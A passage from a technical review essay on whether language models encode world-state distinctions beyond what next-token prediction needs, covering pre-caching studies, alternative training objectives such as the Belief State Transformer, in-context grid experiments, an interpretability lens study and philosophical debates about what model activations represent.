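| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant discs, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the influences of pre-caching and sharing are positive. This would explain why the network encodes these discs and why it encodes them less well. It also suggests a cause of the bias towards next-token partitions that Vafa and colleagues reported. Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, sharing contributes over three times as much as pre-caching to the encoding of irrelevant discs.

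The measurements come from one network, 16 central squares and every fourth move, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. The definition of relevance is also slightly too narrow. If a move is legal because it traps discs along two lines, flipping a disc on one line can leave the move legal. The test then counts the discs on both lines as irrelevant, although a predictor has to encode something about at least one of them.

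The results weaken a common argument for detached representations. A network may encode a disc that has no bearing on the next move because the disc matters to a later one, in which case the encoding could still be pragmatic, with a longer horizon. Or the disc's square may matter in other positions, and the weights that compute its state in those positions also compute it in this one.

Sharing could even leave a record that is never needed for prediction. In the copy process, an attention head might fetch the current coin by attending to any recent a or b, and so also pick up the previous block's coin. Training would then have strengthened the record of the previous coin, although that record never reduced the loss. Comparing the network with an untrained one would not reveal that the record is a side effect, because the record arises during training. Such a record fits the definition of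 a detached encoding, but it would not show that training favours a fuller picture of the world.

### Stories and a larger language model

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on excerpts from simple children's stories. The average loss was 3.29 without pre-caching and 2.53 with it. If the losses are in nats, as is usual, they are equivalent to choosing among about 27 and 13 equally likely tokens, respectively.

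Pre-caching made little difference to grammar, however. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about equally well on both kinds of network, and the direct signal influenced these features more than pre-caching did. The exception was a token's position in the original story, which the network has to infer because it sees only a 64-token excerpt. Pre-caching influenced this feature more than the direct signal did in the middle layers.

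Such a large gap is surprising in tiny networks, because Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching was minor in GPT-2 and grew with scale. The networks trained for only 1,000 steps, so part of the gap may reflect slower learning under myopic training. Myopic training also obstructs the many useful operations that, like Conditioned Majority, take two attention layers, so the gap doesn't show that the networks plan ahead.

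Repeating the training run of a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, they used an approximation. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, supplied 16,384 features. They deleted each feature at a token where it was highly active and calculated

Q = total change in predictions after the next token / change in the next-token prediction

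where a Kullback-Leibler divergence measures each change. A high Q suggests pre-caching and a low Q suggests direct learning. After dropping features with little effect, they had 14,565 left.

Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes of Q. The highest Q, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in programs, and the lowest, 0.002, to one for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages. The highest values should be treated with caution because Q is a ratio and becomes enormous when the change in the next-token prediction is close to zero. Q also describes only the finished model, and a feature that now helps predict later tokens may have originally helped predict the next one.

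Finally, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps on Gemma's activations to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. If pre-caching explains why such predictions work, the maps should rely on features with a high Q, but they relied on those less than on others. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about what linear maps can read, but a feature such as "inside a class definition" could help later positions through attention without indicating any particular token.

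### Predicting from both ends

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) adds to the training signal instead of blocking part of it. It trains two encoders together, one that reads the start of a string forwards and one that reads the end backwards. The network uses both encodings to predict the token just after the start and the token just before the end, for every choice of start and end. When the network generates text, the backward encoder receives an empty ending.

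They prove that if all these predictions are exact, the forward encoding contains everything the start reveals about the future. Write s for the start and x(t+1), …, x(T) for the remaining tokens. Then

P(future | s) = P(x(T) | s) × P(x(T−1) | s, x(T)) × … × P(x(t+1) | s, x(t+2), …, x(T))

The network learns to predict each factor, which is the probability of a token given the start and everything after that token. Someone with only the forward encoding could therefore generate the future from its last token back to its first. Hu and colleagues call any encoding with this property a belief state. A belief state must determine the causal state, but it need not list probabilities for hidden states.

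Next-token training has no such guarantee. Hu and colleagues prove that a next-token predictor can be perfect even if its final activations are not a belief state in their sense. In the copy process, for example, after the first token of a block, the output layer needs only the information that x comes next, and the network can look up the coin later.

"The Belief State Transformer" proves that a network can also learn to predict several future tokens separately without encoding everything about the past that affects them jointly. In Random-Random-XOR, for example, the third bit of each block records whether the first two differ. After the first bit, each later bit taken alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first bit determines only whether the next two match, so a network can give the correct probabilities for each future bit without encoding the first. In the model the paper introduces,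 a backward encoder can supply the third bit, and the first bit then determines the second.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on star graphs, in which several paths lead out from a central node. The network reads a shuffled list of connections, the centre and a goal, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is hard, since every later node has a single way forward. A network trained on next-token prediction quickly learns to follow paths but guesses the first step, so its success rate is at most one in two with two paths and one in five with five.

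| Star graph | Next-token training | Separate predictions of the whole path | Belief State Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of length 5 | Chance | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 5 paths of length 5 | Chance | Fails | Succeeds |
| 2 paths of length 20 | Chance | Fails | Succeeds |

Without either the backward encoder or the previous-token target, the Belief State Transformer also fell to chance.

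This failure differs from the one in the proof because the correct first step is the next token, so the next-token loss requires the network to work it out. Hu and colleagues prove that once a network has learned to follow paths, finding the right first step is at least as hard as learning a parity, which gradient-based training does badly. The extra targets make it easier to learn a distinction that the loss already requires.

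### Predicting the next internal state

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training task that takes less compute. A small second network predicts the transformer's final activations at the next position from its final activations at the current position and the actual next token. The transformer trains on this task and on next-token prediction together.

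If a transformer predicts both the next token and its own next activations exactly, its final activations at each position provably contain everything the history reveals about the future. This is because one can predict a token from the activations, use the token to obtain the next activations, and continue indefinitely. In the copy process, training a transformer to predict its activations therefore makes it carry the coin's outcome forward, as a recurrent network must, instead of looking it up later.

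The proof establishes what information the activations must contain, but doesn't limit what else they can contain. Activations that stored the entire history would also satisfy both conditions, because adding the next token to a stored history gives the next stored history. The same is true of the Belief State Transformer. Both methods require a network to encode distinctions that matter over a long horizon, but neither requires it to discard the copy process's previous coin.

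Teoh and colleagues tested several methods on Vafa and colleagues' random walks through Manhattan. Every method except ordinary training used a horizon of eight steps.

| Training | Valid routes | Same continuations from the same state | Effective dimensions | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
| Several tokens, separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
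| Several tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87.0% |
| Next internal state | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

"Effective dimensions" measures how many directions the activations spread over. Next-latent training used a third as many as next-token training, which suggests that it dropped detail about the route. However, predicting several tokens separately reduced the number nearly as much without improving the result in the third column. The gain from 0.65 to 0.71 is also smaller than the gap between next-token training here (0.65) and in the original study (0.50). Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, so longer training may have helped more than the new objective.

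The benefit was clearer on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Ordinary training solved 33.1 percent of puzzles, the Belief State Transformer 42.3 percent and next-latent training with a one-step horizon 54.8 percent. With eight steps, next-latent training reached 58.7 percent, but multi-token training came close at 57.3 percent. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, the best next-latent version averaged 59.21 percent on standard tests, compared with 58.82 percent for ordinary training. It was slightly worse than ordinary training at predicting the next token.

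*One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* criticises a related approach, in which a network learns a single best guess for the next internal state. Suppose the next state is the square of the current one plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from 0, the best guess for the next state is 0, and using that guess to predict the following state gives 0 again. But the true average two steps ahead is 1, because the average of the squared noise is its variance. Training on one step cannot correct this, because the one-step guess is already the best possible.

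This objection is weaker against Teoh and colleagues, whose second network receives the actual next token. During generation, the model can sample a token and update its state accordingly, so it doesn't have to average over possible futures.

*One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* gives another example, in which a longer training horizon doesn't help. Each value in the sequence is 0.9 times the previous value, plus noise. A predictor trained on single steps had a squared error of 0.998 one step ahead and 5.10 sixteen steps ahead. Training on eight steps at a time left the sixteen-step error unchanged, as did using the true coefficient. The error grows because the future is random, and a model meant to generate realistic futures has to add that noise at each step.

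In the third example, a point rotates around a centre, and the predictor receives noisy readings of only one of the point's two coordinates. A single reading fits two possible positions, from which the point would move in different directions. A predictor given only the latest reading had a sixteen-step error of 0.778, while one given the last eight readings had an error of 0.056, even though it was trained on single steps. No change to the first predictor's loss could have made up for the missing earlier readings.

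### Side effects of predicting several tokens

Training a network to predict further ahead can also blur distinctions it needs. Zhong and colleagues argue that multi-token training pulls together the activations for histories that share a later token, even if the tokens in between differ. Their simplest example has two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A linear model trained on single steps gave the nonexistent move from A to D a score of −4.49, the same as any other wrong move. Adding two-step prediction raised that score to −3.19, but raised the scores of other wrong moves from A only to −4.18. Because C and D both lead to E, the model learned to treat them as partly interchangeable.

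They then trained 12-layer transformers on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan. Their own method, LSE, also requires the network's internal forecasts to match the activations it later reaches on the true route.

| Measurement | Next token | Eight tokens | Eight tokens with LSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe finds the intersection | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Similarity of activations in the same state | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.851 |
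| Compression precision | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Distinction precision | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.285 |
| Distinction recall | 0.210 | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| Valid routes with detours | 0.692 | 0.716 | 0.733 |

With eight-token training, probes found the current intersection more often, but the network's predictions distinguished different states less well. A researcher with only the probe scores would have reported an improvement. Zhong and colleagues write that LSE preserves or even improves distinction precision, but at eight tokens it did not restore the precision lost in multi-token training. It did raise the compression score, which multi-token training alone had barely changed.

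### Labels for the true state

All these objectives take their targets from the tokens or from activations the network computed from them. They can change which recoverable distinctions a network keeps and how easily a probe can read them, but they cannot supply information that the tokens lack, such as the copy machine's colour. The backward encoder of the Belief State Transformer may receive the machine's reserve coin as input once the machine has printed it, but the forward encoding still cannot contain the coin in advance.

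Labels for the true state come from outside the tokens. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) used such labels in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* to train eight-layer transformers on a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube. The cube has about 3.67 million states, all within 11 moves of the solution. Given the starting colours of all 24 squares, the network predicts the moves of a shortest solution. The training sequences don't include the cube's intermediate states.

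Gupta and colleagues compared ordinary training with two alternatives. In one, the network learned to predict the colour of every square after each move in random sequences before it learned to solve cubes. In the other, it learned both tasks together. Linear probes read the cube's state more accurately from both of these networks than from the ordinary one. In 36,440 test cases, the researchers also changed the encoded state to that of a different cube. The networks trained on cube states were then more likely than the ordinary one to choose a good move for the new cube.

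All three kinds of network were then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each solved cube. The networks trained on cube states improved more, especially on cubes far from the solution. The network that learned the states first did best, but it had also trained on extra move sequences, so the jointly trained network is the fairer comparison with the ordinary one.

The better probe scores are expected, since the probes tested for the same 24 colours that the labels supplied during training. They also don't show that a network would keep unneeded detail without labels. Including the colour of every square in the loss makes those colours part of the task, so even a purely pragmatic encoding has to include them.

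In the cube experiment, the starting state and the moves determined every label, so the labels only made recoverable information easier to learn. Labels can add information when several generators fit the same observations. In Boyle and Petersen's example of reported changes between coin flips, the reports can never show which face the coin favours, but a few labelled flips would probably identify it. A network trained with those labels could then identify the face of nearly every flip in a long new record of changes from the same coin.

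Labels for the copy machine's colour would not help in this way, because the machine picks its colour separately for each run. The network could encode the colour of a new run only if it received that colour as an input.

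## Language models trained on text from an unknown source

Researchers can write down the rules of the copy machine, Othello and the Rubik's cube, but nobody can write down the rules that produced the letters, novels, news reports and programs used to train a large language model. The source of that text includes the writers, their motives and the world they write about. The proofs still hold because they apply to any source, but researchers cannot calculate most of the quantities in them.

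### What researchers lose without a generator

One such quantity is the probe ceiling. In a hypothetical collection of letters, 100 people decline an invitation, saying they have a cold. The collection also includes everything they later wrote to their hosts, and five of them eventually confess that they invented the cold. Perhaps ten lied and half of them confessed, or perhaps five lied and all of them confessed. If unconfessed lies read exactly like honest excuses, both populations produce the same text, and no amount of it could show which is real. The ceiling is the best possible accuracy in sorting the 95 who never confessed into liars and honest writers. It is 94.7 percent in the first population, where five of the 95 lied, and 100 percent in the second, where none did.

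Researchers can still set lower and upper limits on a ceiling. If a probe correctly labels about 90 percent of a large labelled test set, the ceiling for texts of that kind is at least about 90 percent. An upper limit requires examples of the same text coming from different hidden states, such as the identical phone screens with different clipboard contents.

Researchers also cannot prove that a distinction is unneeded. The number of future tokens they must compare depends on the number of hidden states, and when that number is unknown, they can't safely stop checking at any length. A novel may mention in its first chapter that a character is left-handed and use the fact only in its thirtieth. Researchers can show that a detail matters by finding one continuation that depends on it, but failing to find one among a thousand doesn't settle the question. They can argue that the exact wording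 of an old sentence rarely matters once its content is clear, but this is a judgement about how people write, and it could be wrong for a poem or a contract.

### Facts about one text and facts about the whole corpus

A network can encode much more about facts that stay the same across most of its training texts, such as the capital of Poland in a modern corpus, than about facts that vary from text to text, such as a speaker's unstated intention. This is because its weights carry information from the training texts to every new text.

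Let X be a new text, S a hidden fact about it, such as the writer's intention, and D the training corpus. Let K stand for everything that stays constant across the corpus, including how often people in a given situation lie. The network computes its activations A from X and from weights that depend on D. If the new text is otherwise independent of the training corpus, then

I(K;A) ≤ I(K;X,D)

I(S;A|X,K) = 0

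The first line allows activations to carry facts that the prompt doesn't mention, as far as the corpus reveals them. The second means training can supply the general odds but not the answer for this writer. In the example of the invented colds, a network could learn from the corpus that five writers in 100 confess. It could not learn how many lied, although that number is constant across the corpus, or whether a particular writer who didn't confess had lied.

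Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reviews an example of the first kind of fact. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from language models' activations. The prompts named the places and events, so most of the information about their locations and dates had to come from the models' weights.

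Which facts a network can encode depends partly on what its training data includes. If the copy machine's training data included a note of a run's colour, a network could encode that colour. Similarly, a network trained on a politician's memoir could encode what she meant by an ambiguous speech that the memoir explains.

### Different meanings behind the same text

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies to one islander while posing as the other. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the word with the fruit.

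Suppose the islanders had used "coconut" for some other fruit but sent the same messages. The octopus would have learned the same patterns, so it could not tell from its memory which fruit they meant. This happens less often the more the islanders write. A few messages about eating coconuts would fit many fruits, but messages about cracking the shells and drinking the water inside would fit far fewer.

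Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) study a precise version of the problem in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner never observes what an expression refers to, but it can ask whether two expressions have the same value. The answers are an idealised form of assertions in text, such as a line in a program stating that two quantities are equal. The learner must turn each expression into a representation. A second procedure, which cannot ask further questions, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

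If every expression has the same value in every context, a learner can provably represent expressions so that two representations match exactly when the expressions have the same value. The learner lists all expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first expression on the list that is equal to it. In arithmetic, 2 + 3 and 4 + 1 would both be represented by 5, if 5 came before every other expression equal to it.

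The task can become impossible if values depend on context. For example, an expression might mean "n is less than M", where the context sets n and the language fixes M. In a language where M is infinite, the expression is always true. A learner in that language has to stop asking questions at some point. If the largest n it has tried is 1,000, it would have received the same answers in a language where M is 1,001. It would therefore produce the same representation for both languages, although the expression is false in the second when n is 1,001. No fixed number of questions is enough for every possible M.

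Even in the positive result, the learner recovers only which expressions are equal, not what their values are. If someone swapped the values of 5 and 6 throughout the language and adjusted every other meaning to fit, every question about equality would have the same answer. The coin example has the same limit, since the reports never show whether the coin favours heads or tails.

Neither result applies directly to language models. Training on a fixed corpus provides no way to choose which questions get answered, and people seldom write down what everyone takes for granted. But text contains far more than statements of equality, and a model can be useful without being right about every possible context. The impossibility proof concerns perfect recovery across a whole class of languages, so it doesn't establish how much of English a network could recover.

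### What writers observe

The main reply to Bender and Koller is that people observe the world and write about it. A difference that matters to people usually affects what some of them write, so most such differences probably leave some trace in a large corpus. Colour is a good test because a text-only model has never received light. According to Williams, Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people, and found modest but statistically significant agreement.

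*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that a chatbot's only link to Birmingham runs through what other people have written, but that people, too, often talk about things they have only heard or read about. Williams raises a difficulty for theories that depend on such links. People constantly write about absent, future and fictional things, so a word's presence is a poor sign that its referent is nearby.

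This reply is much stronger for facts that many people write about than for a single writer's circumstances. Thousands of texts mention Warsaw, and the accurate ones tend to outweigh errors in the others. If a man has told nobody why he declined an invitation, a larger corpus doesn't help a model learn his reason. Images and actions can distinguish states that produce the same text, but only if the image or the result of the action differs between those states.

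### A grid learned from a single prompt

A prompt can also define a small world whose structure the researcher knows, even though the source of the model's training text is unknown. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated everyday words to the squares of a grid or the points of a line, with 16 or 25 words in each. Grid prompts listed the words visited on a random walk, and line prompts listed random pairs of neighbours. The researchers gave these prompts to four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and one called OLMo 2. As the prompts grew longer, the activations for neighbouring words generally moved closer together, until distances between activations resembled distances on the grid or line.

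The models then had to use the structure. They reliably gave a valid next word when the walk was in their own unfinished reply, which they only had to continue, but struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The activations reflected the grid at least as well in the second case, so a poorer encoding doesn't explain the failure.

A harder test gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy on the four-by-four grid was about 40 percent. For the two-step rule, a model could be right a third of the time by guessing a word that wasn't already in the prompt. The grid allows only eight such pairs, and the six in the prompt used 12 of the 16 words, leaving the word in the question and three possible answers. When the prompt instead listed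 each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 percent, so they could learn the rule.

Lepori and colleagues call an encoding *inert* if a probe or similar measure can detect it but the model doesn't use it for the task. They also tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Newer models have since replaced them. These models did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the grid outright.

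The inert grid need not be a detached representation, because predicting the walk already requires much of it. To predict the next word, a model has to encode which words are neighbours, and the neighbours determine the whole grid. Attention could also produce the layout as a side effect, since mixing each word's code with those of the words around it in the walk makes the codes of neighbours more similar. The rule test is closer to Gärdenfors's test of whether an animal takes a new shortcut, because the walk never jumps two squares. In the rule test, the encoding mostly failed to provide what a useful inner map should.

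*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) shows that the failure depends partly on the prompt. Matsutani and colleagues gave the models up to 32 solved examples before the test question. Each example had its own walk and different words on the squares, so the models could not copy the layout. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. Examples from grids of a different shape also helped.

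The probes would not have revealed this improvement, because they recovered which words were neighbours about as well with no examples as with 32. But they found this information in a different place when the prompt had examples. A probe trained on activations from prompts with examples failed on activations from prompts without them. The study also reports that the average shift in activations was nearly perpendicular to the two to four directions that encoded the grid. The angle is weak evidence by itself, and less convincing than the probes' failure to transfer, because a random direction in 2,560 dimensions would typically make an angle of about 88 degrees with a two-dimensional plane.

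Matsutani and colleagues also repeatedly erased the grid directions, retraining the probe each time, and compared the damage with the damage from erasing unrelated directions. The extra damage from erasing the grid directions was larger when the prompt included examples, so the models were using the encoded grid more. The researchers describe this use as still partial and attribute some of the improvement to shortcuts such as ruling out words already used.

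The two studies separate encoding a distinction from using it, but they do not show that a model keeps distinctions its training never rewarded. In ordinary text, a question about a set of relations often comes pages after they are introduced, so pretraining could favour encoding the relations before any question appears. Such an encoding would be pragmatic, because it would help with predictions much later in the text.

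### Concepts that are neither the input nor the next word

In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make a model produce, immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated

J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(layer, t)

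over 1,000 prompts and over all positions t′ from t onwards. Here h(layer, t) is the list of activations at position t, and the derivative measures how a small change there alters the final layer at t′. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word.

In one prompt, the model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps changed the answer to match the new concept in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median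 of about 17 percent of the network's depth. This suggests that the spider direction did not work only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

This is good evidence that the models compute with concepts that are neither copies of the input nor predictions of the next token. It doesn't show that they encode distinctions they don't need for predicting the next token. The number of legs depends on the animal, so a model that works out the answer in two steps has to represent the spider first.

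Another experiment comes closer. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange", which is irrelevant to how the word ends. Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. The model was encoding something it didn't need for the copied text. However, the user had asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits and might mention them next, so even a pragmatic encoding could include them.

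The lens can also miss information that a model is using, so an empty reading doesn't prove that the information is absent. When models continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, they broke the lines in about the right place, which requires information about their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer but not where the model broke its lines.

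The greater problem for detachment is that the lens, like an intervention, can detect only what affects a model's words. The ratio that Rofin and colleagues calculated for features in Gemma 2 has the same limitation.

### World, class or text

Even if researchers could establish exactly which distinctions a language model keeps, they might still disagree about what its activations represent. After a fresh a in the copy process, an activation that tracks the coin could represent the coin, the class of machine states with the same future, or the letter a in the text. All three occur together in every run, so a probe for one is also a probe for the others.

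Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that philosophers ask for more than a correlation because a representation must be able to be wrong. If a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees, a purely causal theory implies that the response means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Many theories therefore appeal to the response's function, which is what it is supposed to detect given the history that selected it, an approach called teleosemantics.

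*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) uses teleosemantics to challenge claims about world models. It argues that features of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later fine-tuning directs them towards human beliefs. The best case for the first half of this argument is an example from Williams. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and still wrote "Warsaw", then predicting "Warsaw" would still be correct by the standard of next-token training, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also argues that the models represent something linguistic, in this case a class of appropriate texts that their makers define.

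In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's internal states can be about the world. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, fine-tuning on human preferences favours internal states that help produce factually accurate answers. If those states survived training because they improved accuracy, tracking the facts is part of their function. Images and a body are then neither necessary nor sufficient for states to be about the world, because that depends on whether the learning history selected for tracking it.

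Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that this history gets its connection to the world from the human raters. Raters who all believed that Warsaw was still the capital would reward the wrong answer. A defender can reply that selection often works through an imperfect sign. Williams gives the example of frogs, which snap at small dark flying things. The habit survived because those things were usually food. A rater's belief could similarly be an imperfect sign of the fact. This reply is plausible where raters check answers against reliable sources, but much weaker where they share an error.

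Williams instead takes a structural view, on which a set of activations can represent a set of things if relations among the activations match relations among the things. Such matches are easy to find, so the system must also use the match, and its success must depend on how close the match is. "Sydney" probably occurs with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, although Canberra is the capital, so word statistics and the facts about capitals sometimes differ. To test which of the two patterns a model represents, researchers could adjust its activations to fit one more closely, then the other, and compare the effects on its performance. For a model trained only on prediction, performance would mean giving probable text, even if the text is false.

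Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment. They moved activations for city names away from the values that a probe associated with the correct coordinates, which made the models worse at naming each city's country. Williams points out that they scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text, and that they didn't test word statistics as an alternative explanation.

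Even the full experiment could not distinguish between two states of the world that produce exactly the same text, so a theory that bases content only on predictive success should assign it to the whole class of states that produce that text. The objection about the frog is weaker here because a predictor gets the same loss in either state, whereas a frog gets food from the fly and a sting from the bee.

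Externalist theories of reference avoid this conclusion by appealing to what caused the text. Millière and Buckner describe Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a model's words can refer through the chain of use connecting those words to things, just as a person can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. On this view, a model trained on the islanders' telegrams would refer to coconuts if the islanders had been eating coconuts. A second model with identical weights, trained on identical telegrams about another fruit, would refer to that fruit. No experiment on the two models could reveal the difference, because it would lie entirely in the history of their training text.
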